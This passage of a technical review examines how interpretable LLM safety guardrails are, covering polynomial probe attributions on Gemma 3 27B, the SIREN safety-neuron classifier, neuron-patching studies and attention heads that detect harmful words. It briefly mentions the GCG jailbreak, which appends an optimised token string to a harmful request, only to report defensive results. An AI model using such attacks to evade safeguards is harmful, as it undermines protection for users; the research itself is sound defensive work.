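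For Gemma 3 27B, the degree-2 logit is the sum of the constant, 5,376 linear contributions, 5,376 squares and 14,448,000 pairs. The higher terms divide in the same way, except that the formula for triples starts with 6 instead of 2. But the lists soon become unmanageable, with 3.7 × 10¹⁶ groups of five. Oldfield and colleagues stop at pairs, so they explain the verdict of a polynomial cut off after its quadratic term. The full classifier may give the same request a different logit.

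### Why a neural-network probe does not split this way

Oldfield and colleagues say MLP probes offer no way to trace combinations of neurons as directly as the TPC does. Their MLP probe multiplies z by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero (ReLU) and takes a weighted sum of the rest.

A list of each coordinate's contribution to a probe's score leaves out interactions between coordinates, even when the probe has only one hidden unit. For example, if the score is max(0, z₁ − z₂), then at z = (3, 1) it is 2, which can be split into 3 from the first coordinate and −1 from the second. At z = (1, 3) the score is 0 and neither coordinate contributes. The weight on z₁ is therefore 1 or 0 depending on z₂.

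An MLP's logit can also be broken down exactly for any single request. Given which hidden units are active, the MLP reduces to a weighted sum whose terms add up to the logit. But unlike the polynomial, it has no fixed weight for each pair of neurons that applies to every request. Judging by its parameter count, the MLP probe that Oldfield and colleagues matched to the TPC on Gemma has 257 hidden units, each of which can be active for one request and inactive for another. Contributions can therefore differ between two requests because the activations differ, the weights in the sum differ, or both, whereas in the polynomial only the activations can differ.

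### A request for bomb-making instructions

In their worked example, Oldfield and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for instructions for making a nuclear bomb and averaged the model's token vectors at layer 40. The TPC, cut off after the quadratic term, returned a logit of 18.11, which corresponds to a probability about one part in 73 million below 1.

They then took the neurons in the few pairs with the highest contributions and plotted the interactions among all of those neurons. Neuron 4830 raised the logit by 0.005 in combination with neuron 2483 and by another 0.005 with neuron 4916, but lowered it by 0.002 with neuron 1960. Because the plot includes only neurons from the top pairs, other pairs in the table may have lowered the logit by more.

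The top pair adds about 0.005 to the logit of 18.11, or 0.03 per cent. Deleting it would leave a logit of about 18.105 and the same verdict. If no pair adds more than 0.005, a reviewer who read the hundred largest would have accounted for at most 0.5 of the 18.11. These shares are only a rough guide, because positive and negative contributions cancel across millions of pairs.

The 18.11 also includes the constant and the linear part, and Oldfield and colleagues do not say how large those are. The linear part may well make up most of it, since the request is blatantly harmful and the linear probe caught almost every such request in HarmBench. If the linear logit was already high, the cascade would have stopped before computing any pairs, and the 5,376 linear contributions would be the natural explanation. A jailbreak that the linear probe misses and the quadratic term catches would be a much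 better test of whether pairs explain anything.

Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that the combinations are dense and "lack obvious legibility to humans". Besides switching to more meaningful units, they suggest forcing the polynomial to use only a few neurons.

An operator can shorten the list by adding half of each pair's contribution to each of its two neurons, along with the neuron's linear contribution and its square. In the three-coordinate example, the first coordinate gets 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0, the second −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.1 and the third −0.6. With the constant, these add up to 1.1, the logit with the quadratic term included. For Gemma, this cuts 14.4 million numbers to 5,376, but the shorter list no longer shows which neurons interacted.

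### Raw or rescaled activations

The contributions also depend on the scale of z. Oldfield and colleagues rescaled the activations with scikit-learn before training any of their probes, but they do not specify whether z in their formula for cᵢⱼ refers to the raw or the rescaled activations. It presumably refers to the rescaled ones, because the trained weights give the right logit only for inputs on the scale used in training.

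The choice can make a big difference. Suppose the rescaling subtracts each coordinate's average over the training requests, and the averages for two coordinates are 10 and 5. A request with raw values of 12 and 7 has rescaled values of 2 and 2. If the quadratic term is simply the product of the rescaled values, the pair contributes 4. In raw values the same term is

(z₁ − 10)(z₂ − 5) = z₁z₂ − 5z₁ − 10z₂ + 50 = 84 − 60 − 70 + 50 = 4

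The score has not changed, but now the pair contributes 84, and the single coordinates take away 130.

Contributions measured from the training average are probably more useful, since they show how a request differs from a typical one. They also show why describing a pair as "present", as Oldfield and colleagues do, is misleading. Residual coordinates can be negative, and two that are both well below average have a positive product, just like two well above it.

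Shapley values avoid this particular ambiguity. They are a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, and SHAP is a software library that applies the rule to classifiers. According to SHAP's *Explaining a model that uses standardized features*, rescaling inputs one at a time leaves their Shapley values unchanged, but a transformation that mixes the inputs changes them, which is a more serious problem for neurons.

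### Whose reasoning the numbers describe

Oldfield and colleagues call the pair contributions a "mechanistically faithful" explanation. The contributions are faithful to the classifier because they add up to its logit. We would need evidence beyond this sum to show that they also describe how Gemma recognises a request for a bomb, or that they help a reviewer decide whether a flag was right.

Gemma doesn't use the classifier to generate its reply. Its later layers apply their own weights to the residual stream, so a neuron can have a large weight in the guardrail and hardly affect what Gemma writes. The forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more expressive a probe is, the more its success reflects the probe rather than the model. This seems relevant to the TPC, which is much more expressive than a linear probe.

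Averaging over tokens widens the gap. The classifier multiplies two averages, and the product of two averages over T tokens is

zᵢzⱼ = (1/T²) Σₜ Σₛ hₜᵢhₛⱼ

where hₜᵢ is coordinate i at token t. The sum includes products of values from different tokens. Take a request with two tokens, (4, 0) and (0, 4). The average is (2, 2) and the product is 4, even though the product at each token is zero. In a request of ten tokens, 90 of the 100 products in the sum combine different tokens. Neurons 4830 and 2483 may never have been large at the same place in the request, so their "interaction" could exist only in the classifier. Attention does let Gemma combine information from different tokens, but it does not do so by multiplying these averages.

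To link a pair to Gemma's behaviour, a researcher would have to alter those coordinates while the model runs and see whether the reply changes. Oldfield and colleagues report no experiment of this kind, but Guda's *content based privilege transformer residual streams* suggests a possible design. As models generated text, Guda scrambled a small set of directions at every step. These were the directions along which the residual stream varied most between prompts, after removing the direction of the predicted token. The text first changed at token 1.2 on average, compared with token 22.9 when Guda scrambled random directions. A similar comparison between the top pairs and random pairs would show whether the top pairs affect Gemma's replies.

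A reviewer who reads that the pair of neurons 4830 and 2483 added 0.005 can't tell what either neuron responds to. A list of a thousand such statements doesn't help unless someone first works out what the neurons respond to.

### The same verdict in rotated coordinates

That work may not have an answer to find, because the division into pairs depends on the choice of axes. Take z = (1, 1) and a classifier with the score 2z₁z₂, which is 2. The whole score comes from the pair. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the coordinates become

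z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

In these coordinates, the request is (√2, 0) and the classifier is z₁′² − z₂′². Multiplying out the squares gives 2z₁z₂ again, so every request keeps its old score. This request still scores 2, but all of that now comes from the square of the first coordinate and none from the pair.

One can rotate a language model's residual stream in the same way, as Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. Every operation that reads from the stream or writes to it uses a matrix, so one can adjust the matrices to compensate for the rotation. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a model with 200 million parameters, after simplifying its normalisation to treat all coordinates alike. Random rotations barely changed its test loss from the original value of about 3.02. This freedom to rotate the stream is the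 formal reason a concept need not line up with any single residual coordinate.

Gemma 3 is harder to rotate because its layers normalise each block's output, multiply every coordinate by its own learned scale, and add the result directly to the residual stream. No matrix follows the scaling to absorb a rotation, so a rotated Gemma 3 would need an extra matrix at each of these points. Apart from rounding, it would still produce the same text, and a guardrail rotated to match would give the same verdicts, but the list of top pairs would be completely different.

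The contributions of the TPC's 64 directions, λᵣ(z·uᵣ)², do survive a rotation, because a dot product stays the same when both vectors turn together. They also make a far shorter list than 14.4 million pairs. But even they are not unique. For every request,

z₁² + z₂² = ½(z₁ + z₂)² + ½(z₁ − z₂)²

and at z = (1, 1) the left side divides the score into 1 + 1 while the right side divides it into 2 + 0. Two classifiers can thus agree on every request and still give different exact explanations. Exactness is a weaker property than it sounds.

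### Are residual coordinates special in practice?

A defender of neuron-level attributions can reply that trained models do not treat all coordinates alike. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times those of any other. Elhage and colleagues later saw the same effect in their small model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached an absolute value above 6 at some point.

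They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation vector would follow a bell curve and have a kurtosis of 3. The real activations had far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the original axes stand out, at least statistically.

The main suspected cause is Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded this after ruling out normalisation and rounding errors. Caples and Neuhaus tested it in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on simple children's stories. The excess kurtosis of the activations (the amount above 3) rose past 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with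 stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. However, the run with stochastic gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Other experiments also suggest that the optimiser contributes to the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that they almost disappeared when a modified version of Adam kept its running statistics in rotated coordinates. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that lowering the learning rate or increasing a constant in Adam's formula slowed the growth of kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model. The evidence for Adam's role is strong in small models, but it is less clear how much of the effect Adam explains in a model the size of Gemma 3 27B.

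If the outliers are a by-product of training, they need not mean anything. *S2D* (2026) takes roughly this position, treating the main directions in a model's weights as meaningful and their extreme magnitudes as mostly an artefact of optimisation. Elhage and colleagues also have good evidence for it. They trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the ordinary model although their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam trains worse when one rotates the entire parameter space, but that rotation also mixes weights from different layers, so the result is weak evidence about the residual coordinates in particular.

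Yet the outliers do affect finished models. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001 per cent of all parameters, badly disrupted BERT-family models. It traced the outliers to large scaling factors and biases that occur in the same dimension throughout the model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers serve to shrink the other entries in a vector, because normalisation divides every entry by the vector's overall size. When the researchers gave a model a separate learned scale for each coordinate before the normalisation, the persistent outlier disappeared and the peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988.

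Gemma 3 has outliers of this kind. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. Some of Gemma 3's massive activations overflow the 16-bit format float16, whose largest value is about 65,500. The paper cites earlier work that traced the overflow to the normalisation of each block's output, the same step that gives Gemma's residual coordinates their individual scales.

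They then set the massive activations to zero at the point where they first appeared and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles, perplexity rose from 6.9 to 172 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 for Gemma 3 12B. They did not report a result for the 27B model. When they instead replaced the 12B model's massive activations with their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.49.

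This last result counts against using such coordinates as explanations. If the model works just as well with a coordinate held constant, that coordinate can be essential to the model and still carry no information about whether someone is asking for a bomb. Some outliers may carry more information. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work that found their size to be highly correlated with how often a token occurs in the training data. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features learned by sparse autoencoders align with outlier coordinates, which would support using these coordinates as explanations if it holds up.

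Most pairs probably involve no outlier. If Gemma 3 27B had the same share of outliers as layers at the high end of the typical range in the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, about 5 per cent of its coordinates would be outliers, and only about 0.2 per cent of pairs would contain two. Oldfield and colleagues do not say whether neuron 4830 is an outlier. The reply therefore weakens the rotation argument for a few coordinates without showing that any of them has a meaning a reviewer could use. There is a stronger case for treating MLP neurons as natural units, but that does not establish whether people can interpret them.

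### What an exact split could still do

An attribution can be useful to a guardrail's builder even if the neurons are unlabeled. Suppose one coordinate contributes heavily to most false alarms and little to correct flags. The builder can hold that coordinate at its training average, rerun the validation requests and count how many false alarms disappear. This test only requires contributions that are exact for the classifier, which the TPC provides.

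Request length is one spurious cue to check for. Massive activations tend to sit on a few tokens, often the first one. A value of 60,000 on the first token adds 6,000 to the average of a ten-token request but only 60 to the average of a 1,000-token request. If the guardrail includes that token in its average, the coordinate becomes a fairly good measure of how short the request is. A classifier could learn to rely on it if harmful and harmless requests in the training set differ in length.

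*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) uses two measures that would help identify such a coordinate. One compares the largest average magnitude of any coordinate with the median, and the other compares the most prominent coordinate's magnitude on the first token with its magnitude over all tokens. Anyone who runs Gemma 3 27B could calculate both to see whether neuron 4830 stands out.

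Attributions could also be used to compare two false alarms, such as the love-story and skydiving prompts that the TPC flagged in ToxicChat. Because the weights are fixed, the difference between the two logits is exactly the sum of the differences between their contributions. If the same contributions drove both flags, one fix might remove both. Oldfield and colleagues list these prompts without their attributions, so it is unclear whether the flags share a cause.

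Such a comparison should probably start with the 64 directions, because pairs can mislead. In the three-coordinate example, the request (2, −1, 0.5) and a new one, (0, 2, 0), both get a quadratic term of 0.8 from the classifier's only quadratic direction, since their dot products with it are 2 and −2. For the first request, the term divides into 0.4 from a pair and 0.2 from each of two squares. For the second, all of it comes from one square, so the pairs make the two requests look unrelated. The builder could then look up the training requests with the largest dot products, separately for each sign, and read them for a common theme.

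Oldfield and colleagues did not test any of this. Their evidence on attribution is a single prompt that the classifier got right, and no reviewers were involved. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of correct flags and false alarms, show some reviewers only the score and others the score with its attribution, and count how often each group could tell correct flags from false alarms.

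## SIREN and other guardrails built from selected safety neurons

A list of 14.4 million pair contributions is too long for anyone to read. An obvious way to shorten it is to select a small set of neurons first and build the guardrail from those alone. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SIREN this way in *LLM Safety From Within*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They call the selected units "safety neurons". Other researchers use the same term for units that they selected differently and whose effect on the model's replies they tested directly.

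### How SIREN chooses its neurons

SIREN's first stage trains a separate linear probe on each layer of the model, using activations averaged over the tokens. Each probe minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on its weights:

loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|)

This L1 penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is, so training tends to leave a weight at exactly zero unless using the neuron reduces the classification loss by more than the weight adds to the penalty.

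Jiao and colleagues then rank each layer's neurons by absolute weight and keep the fewest top-ranked neurons whose combined share of the total exceeds a threshold η. Suppose a layer has five neurons with absolute weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The total is 2, so their shares are 45, 30, 15, 7.5 and 2.5 per cent. Setting η to 0.6 keeps the first two neurons, and setting it to 0.8 keeps the first three.

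The second stage joins the surviving activations from all layers into one long vector. Before joining them, SIREN multiplies each layer's activations by

α = (f − f_min)/(f_max − f_min)

where f is the F1 of that layer's probe on validation data. If three layers score 70, 75 and 79, their factors are 0, 0.56 and 1, so the weakest layer drops out altogether. A small neural network with two or three hidden layers turns the vector into a verdict. The language model itself stays unchanged. When Jiao and colleagues gave every layer the same factor instead, average F1 fell by 1.3 points on both of the models they tried.

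### What SIREN counts as a neuron

Jiao and colleagues describe two kinds of input, residual streams and "feedforward network activations", so SIREN's neurons could be residual coordinates or MLP neurons. They count 32,706 features for Llama 3.2 1B, which is close to the model's 32,768 residual coordinates (16 layers of 2,048) and far below its 131,072 MLP neurons. SIREN's neurons therefore seem to be residual coordinates or entries in the output of a feed-forward block, which has the same width and axes. In either case, rotating the residual stream would change the list of selected neurons.

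On Llama 3.2 1B, a selection threshold of η = 0.6 keeps 571 features (1.75 per cent) and gives an average F1 of 84.0. Raising η to 0.9 keeps 4,214 features (12.9 per cent) and gives 85.8. With η = 1, which removes the cutoff, F1 is 85.7. Selection therefore makes the guardrail smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but on this model it doesn't make the guardrail more accurate. On Qwen3 0.6B, the best threshold beats η = 1 by 0.7 points. Jiao and colleagues recommend thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 and state in their appendix that these keep 10 to 50 per cent of each layer, which cannot be right for the 571 features kept on Llama at η = 0.6.

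The selected neurons may not be the ones that matter, for two reasons. First, the ranking depends on the scale of the activations. A coordinate with values around 100 and a weight of 0.01 contributes as much to the score as one with values around 1 and a weight of 1, but it ranks far lower. Some residual coordinates are far larger than others, and Jiao and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations. Second, some neurons may be redundant. If two neurons carry the same signal, the L1 penalty is the same whether one has a weight of 1 or each has a weight of 0.5, so which of them is selected can depend on chance. Redundancy is likely here because each layer adds to the residual stream without replacing it, so a coordinate in one layer should be strongly correlated with the same coordinate in the next.

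### SIREN against guard models

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on about 236,500 examples from seven safety datasets and tested it on the same seven benchmarks. They compared it with guard models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same four backbones (the underlying language models). The scores are macro-F1:

| Backbone | SIREN, average | Guard model, average | SIREN, WildGuardMix | Guard model, WildGuardMix |
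|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 | 86.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 81.3 |

SIREN has the higher average on every backbone. Qwen3Guard, the stronger of the two guard families, still beats it on WildGuardMix and ToxicChat.

The averages favour SIREN, as the earlier comparison favoured the TPC, because SIREN learned each benchmark's labelling rules from its training data. The biggest gap is on OpenAI-Moderation, where SIREN scores 91.2 on Qwen3 4B and Qwen3Guard scores 78.3. SIREN's training data included 1,344 of that dataset's 1,680 texts, exactly four fifths, so the test texts presumably came from the same small pool. Without this benchmark, SIREN's average lead on Qwen3 4B falls from 3.3 points to 1.7.

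Training data can make a large difference to a guard model's score. Llama Guard 3 1B scores 78.6 on WildGuardMix in this comparison, but a version that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on that dataset scored 89.9, higher than SIREN on any backbone. Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the guard models' activations, which raised the average score from 77.0 to 87.1 for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard 4B. The activations evidently held information that could match the benchmarks' labels better than the guard models' own verdicts did.

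SIREN's precision and recall are close to each other on every benchmark, which Jiao and colleagues consider another advantage. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, by contrast, has a recall of 95 per cent on one dataset and 63 per cent on another. A classifier trained on each dataset's labels will tend to flag about the right number of items in each. This is a simpler explanation for SIREN's balance than Jiao and colleagues' speculation that general-purpose models represent harm consistently.

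It is also hard to tell how much the choice of neurons contributes to SIREN's performance. On Qwen3 4B, the best single-layer probes reach about 79, and SIREN scores about 8 points more. Jiao and colleagues attribute the gain to combining layers. But SIREN also replaces the linear probe with a neural network, and they don't report results for a linear classifier on all layers or a neural network on one layer.

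### 250 times fewer parameters

For Qwen3 4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, while the guard model fine-tuned from the same backbone has about 4 billion. The claim that SIREN uses 250 times fewer trainable parameters than guard models comes from this comparison. The claim is true of training, which took six hours on one A100 graphics card, but SIREN cannot run without the 4-billion-parameter backbone. SIREN is also about ten times the size of the TPC on Gemma 3 27B.

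Jiao and colleagues also claim a fourfold reduction in computation at inference, because a guard model must generate a label of at least four tokens while SIREN needs only one pass through the backbone. Their formula counts every pass as processing a single token, although the first pass has to process the whole 128-token prompt. When every token is counted, the guard model processes about 131 tokens and SIREN 128, a reduction of about 2 per cent. SIREN would still respond sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for one token before computing the next. As with the probes on Gemma, the deployers who save a lot of computation are those who already serve the backbone. SIREN has no published results on Gemma 3, and its largest backbone has 8 billion parameters.

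### Unseen data and unfinished replies

Jiao and colleagues also tested SIREN on Think, a benchmark from the developers of Qwen3Guard. It consists of reasoning text that three models wrote in response to harmful prompts, with human labels for safety violations. SIREN beat the guard models on text from all three, and with the 8B backbone its F1 was 11.2 points higher on average. Llama Guard 3 1B scored no better than chance. These results are better evidence than those from the seven benchmarks, because neither SIREN nor the guard models had trained on Think.

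SIREN can also score a reply before it is complete. After each new token, it averages the activations so far and runs the same classifier again, without extra training. Human annotators had marked the span where each harmful text in Think becomes unsafe. Jiao and colleagues measured how many of these texts SIREN had flagged by the end of that span, and by 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens later. SIREN had flagged more at every point than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model trained to score incomplete replies.

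However, this test uses only unsafe texts, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Averaging could also delay detection when a long reply turns harmful only near its end. Oddly, SIREN detected more on Qwen3 0.6B than on Qwen3 4B, and Jiao and colleagues offer no firm explanation.

SIREN's classifier can also be applied to one token at a time, which gives every word its own harm score. A reviewer would probably find these scores more useful than the list of neurons, since they point to a place in the text. But they don't break the overall verdict into parts the way the polynomial's contributions do. SIREN's classifier is non-linear, so its score for an average of tokens differs from the average of their individual scores.

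### Comparing a model before and after safety training

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons whose activations change when a model learns to be safe, whereas a probe finds neurons whose activations differ between harmful and harmless text. They studied MLP neurons in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the first Gemma 7B. They trained each model on ordinary conversations, then gave it safety training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which taught it to prefer the safer of two replies.

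For both steps they used a light form of fine-tuning that only multiplies each MLP neuron's activation by a learned factor. The neurons keep their incoming and outgoing weights, so a given neuron has the same function in both versions of the model. Chen and colleagues ran both versions on the same replies to 200 prompts and computed a change score for each neuron:

change score = √(average over tokens of (a_before − a_after)²)

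They kept the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, or 5.7 per cent of those in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma. Most of these neurons changed only slightly. In Llama 2, 876 of roughly 350,000 neurons scored above 0.1.

The method needs two versions of a model whose neurons match. Gemma 3 27B can be downloaded with and without its instruction training, but that training presumably changed all the weights. Chen and colleagues say they do not know how full fine-tuning affects safety neurons.

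### What patching shows that probe weights cannot

As with the TPC, a neuron can have a large weight in a probe without affecting what the model writes. For example, a probe may give a large weight to a neuron that activates more strongly whenever a request mentions chemicals, because many harmful requests in the training set mention them.

Activation patching tests this by replacing activations while the model runs. Chen and colleagues extended the method to whole replies. To generate each token, they run the safety-trained model on the text so far and save the chosen neurons' activations. They then run the earlier model on the same text, overwrite those neurons with the saved values, and add the token it predicts to the text. If the patched model writes safer replies, the chosen neurons must have caused the difference, because nothing else in the model has changed.

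To measure safety, they used a separately trained model that gives each reply a cost score, where lower is safer. On prompts from BeaverTails, the results were:

| Model | Before patching | After patching | Safety-trained model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

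The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, states that about 5 per cent of neurons restore over 90 per cent of safety performance. The 90 per cent figure apparently compares the cost scores themselves (12.6 is 93 per cent of 13.6), not the improvement. On HarmBench, the patch closed 71 to 82 per cent of the gap. These are still large effects from a small share of the neurons, and the patched models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

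Patching 20,000 random neurons with the same distribution across layers had no effect, but this control is weaker than it looks. The safety training only rescaled MLP neurons, so the difference between the two models has to pass through those neurons. A random sample consists mostly of neurons that hardly changed, and overwriting an activation with nearly the same value can't do much. The experiment shows convincingly that the effect of this safety training is concentrated in the neurons it changed most, but not that these neurons are dedicated to safety.

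Jiao and colleagues report no patching or other causal test of SIREN's neurons. A guardrail can be accurate without one, because a signal can predict harm even if the model does not use it. But an operator needs a causal test before saying that the listed neurons caused the model to treat a request as dangerous.

### Predicting a harmful reply

Chen and colleagues also built a guardrail from their neurons. It uses logistic regression on the neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's own reply will be harmful. To get the labels, they let the model reply and check whether the cost score is above zero. SIREN and the TPC predict something different when they judge a prompt. If the model would refuse a request for a bomb, the correct answer for Chen and colleagues' detector is "harmless".

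The detector, trained on 1,500 neurons with prompts from BeaverTails, had an average accuracy of 79.4 per cent on four other datasets. Accuracy hardly improved with more neurons, and even 150 gave decent results. Safety neurons did better on average than random ones, especially when the detector used few neurons. This suggests that a larger random sample contains much of the same information. If so, the neurons that cause safe behaviour are convenient for detection, but a detector could also use others.

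Chen and colleagues then blocked every reply that the detector predicted would be harmful. The remaining replies had safer cost scores on all the benchmarks, for models with and without safety training. These scores are averages over only the remaining replies, so they don't reflect how many harmless replies the detector blocked and can't show whether the guardrail would be tolerable in use.

### Can an MLP neuron detect a harmful word?

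Patching shows that these neurons affect the reply, but not what they do between the request and the refusal. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) argues that detection happens elsewhere. It concludes that an MLP neuron cannot find which word in a request is harmful because it processes each token separately, so any safety-related activity in it must transform a signal already in the residual stream.

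In Chu and colleagues' account, attention heads detect the word that makes a prompt harmful. Each layer has several heads, and each head weights the other tokens in its own way. The researchers used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a model. Detection heads are those in which the final token's attention to that word is much higher when the word is harmful. The researchers also computed a refusal direction, the average difference in the residual stream between replies to the harmful prompts and replies to the neutral ones. Their safety neurons are the MLP neurons that add most to the residual stream along this direction during a refusal.

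Experiments provide causal evidence that safety neurons affect how models respond to harmful requests. In six models, setting the top 1 to 3 per cent of these neurons to zero sharply weakened the attention heads that write refusals, while zeroing random neurons did not. Multiplying the output of the top 1 per cent by 1.5 made all six models safer against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of safe replies rose from 27 to 88 per cent.

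The evidence that detection heads supply the signal is more mixed. Chu and colleagues swapped only the output of those heads between the two prompts in a pair. When they put the neutral prompt's output into the harmful run, the refusal heads' activity moved 20 to 35 per cent of the way to its neutral level in five models, but only 0.7 per cent in Llama 3. The reverse swap had a larger effect, 39 to 71 per cent in those five models and 18 per cent in Llama 3. At least in the first direction, most of the difference must reach the refusal heads by other routes.

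MLP neurons could be one of those routes, because the argument from architecture proves less than Chu and colleagues claim. At the position of the word "bomb", the residual stream begins as the embedding of that word, so a neuron in an early layer can respond to it without information from other tokens. The neuron alone cannot distinguish a request for instructions from a question about history, because that depends on other tokens and so requires attention. The neuron only transforms what the stream already holds, but so does every MLP neuron, whatever it responds to.

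It is reasonable to call safety neurons detectors if this only means that their activations indicate harm, but misleading if it suggests that the model first detects harm there. It is doubtful that the neurons Chu and colleagues selected even indicate harm. They chose neurons that push the model towards refusal, so high activations may show that the model is refusing rather than that the request is harmful. A reviewer who wants to know which words caused a flag would learn more from the detection heads' attention or SIREN's token scores than from a list of these neurons.

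### Is a short list an explanation?

A list of safety neurons would explain very little if it changed with every training run. The lists from Chen and colleagues were stable, overlapping by more than 95 per cent across five pairs of models trained with different random seeds. Chu and colleagues repeated their selection on random samples of 80 per cent of the 51 prompt pairs. The Jaccard index (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either) ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across the six models, which means that about 84 to 95 per cent of one list reappeared on another. This is a mild test, though, because two such samples share about 80 per cent of their prompts.

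Jiao and colleagues used a single seed and do not report how stable SIREN's list of selected neurons is. The project's code page, CSSLab's *SIREN*, gives results for Qwen3 0.6B that differ slightly from the paper's, by up to 1.3 points on one benchmark. It would be useful to know whether the selected neurons also differed, especially since the L1 penalty can make the choice between redundant neurons arbitrary.

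Lists of safety neurons also vary with the definition used. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use another selection method and put the proportion of safety neurons at less than 1 per cent. *Who Transfers Safety?* describes separate safety neurons for individual languages and a small subset that the languages share, so a list found with English prompts may be incomplete for a multilingual service.

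The name "safety neurons" is also questionable. Chen and colleagues trained models to be helpful instead of safe and listed the neurons that changed most. About 15,000 of these were among the 20,000 safety neurons. If the helpfulness list also had 20,000 neurons, the two lists share three quarters of their neurons. When Chen and colleagues copied the helpful Llama 2's activations for the shared neurons into the safe one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points, but its cost score rose by 9.7, meaning it became less safe. Copying in the other direction lowered the cost score by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5. The same neurons can therefore make a reply safer or less safe depending on their activations, so a reviewer can't tell which way a neuron pushed just from its being on the list.

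A neuron-level explanation would also have to describe what each neuron responds to. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this by identifying the tokens that the top safety neurons in Llama 2 make more likely. They found nothing related to safety. One neuron promoted words about food, another conjunctions and another closing brackets. This method shows how a neuron affects the output, not what activates it, so the neurons might still respond to something recognisable. Chen and colleagues concede that they know which neurons affect safety but not how.

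SIREN's selected neurons have no descriptions. Jiao and colleagues show which words the whole classifier scores as most harmful, but not what any single neuron contributes. A reviewer trying to explain a SIREN score would have at least several hundred numbered coordinates and a neural network that combines them. The 150-neuron version of the detector by Chen and colleagues comes closer to offering a useful explanation. It is a logistic regression, so each neuron's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly, and 150 neurons are few enough for a person to study one at a time.

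## Using readable MLP neurons as detectors

Lists of safety neurons are hard to interpret because their builders select the neurons by statistics and only later, if ever, ask what each one responds to. A builder could instead first find out what a model's neurons respond to, then pick those that respond to harmful text and use their activations as the guardrail. This needs no labelled requests or classifier training, but it works only if single neurons have meanings that a person can state.

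MLP neurons are better candidates for detectors than residual coordinates because the nonlinearity fixes their axes. Suppose two hidden units have inputs of 1 and −1, and the nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become (0, −1.41) and the output is (0, 0), which no later rotation can turn back into (1, 0). Residual coordinates are arbitrary because we can rotate them and undo the rotation later, but for MLP neurons a rotation can't always be undone after the nonlinearity. Fixed axes don't make a neuron readable, though, and for several years much of the field believed that most neurons were not.

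### Why researchers turned away from neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image-recognition model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Its activation alone doesn't indicate which of the two is in the picture.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The 2023 explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts in two neurons. In a simplified version of that example, the concepts are directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. "Dog" is (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95), "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59), and the other two concepts take the remaining directions. The dot product of the two neurons' activations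 with a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present. When only "dog" is present, the reading is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and −0.81 for "heart", so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only "dog".

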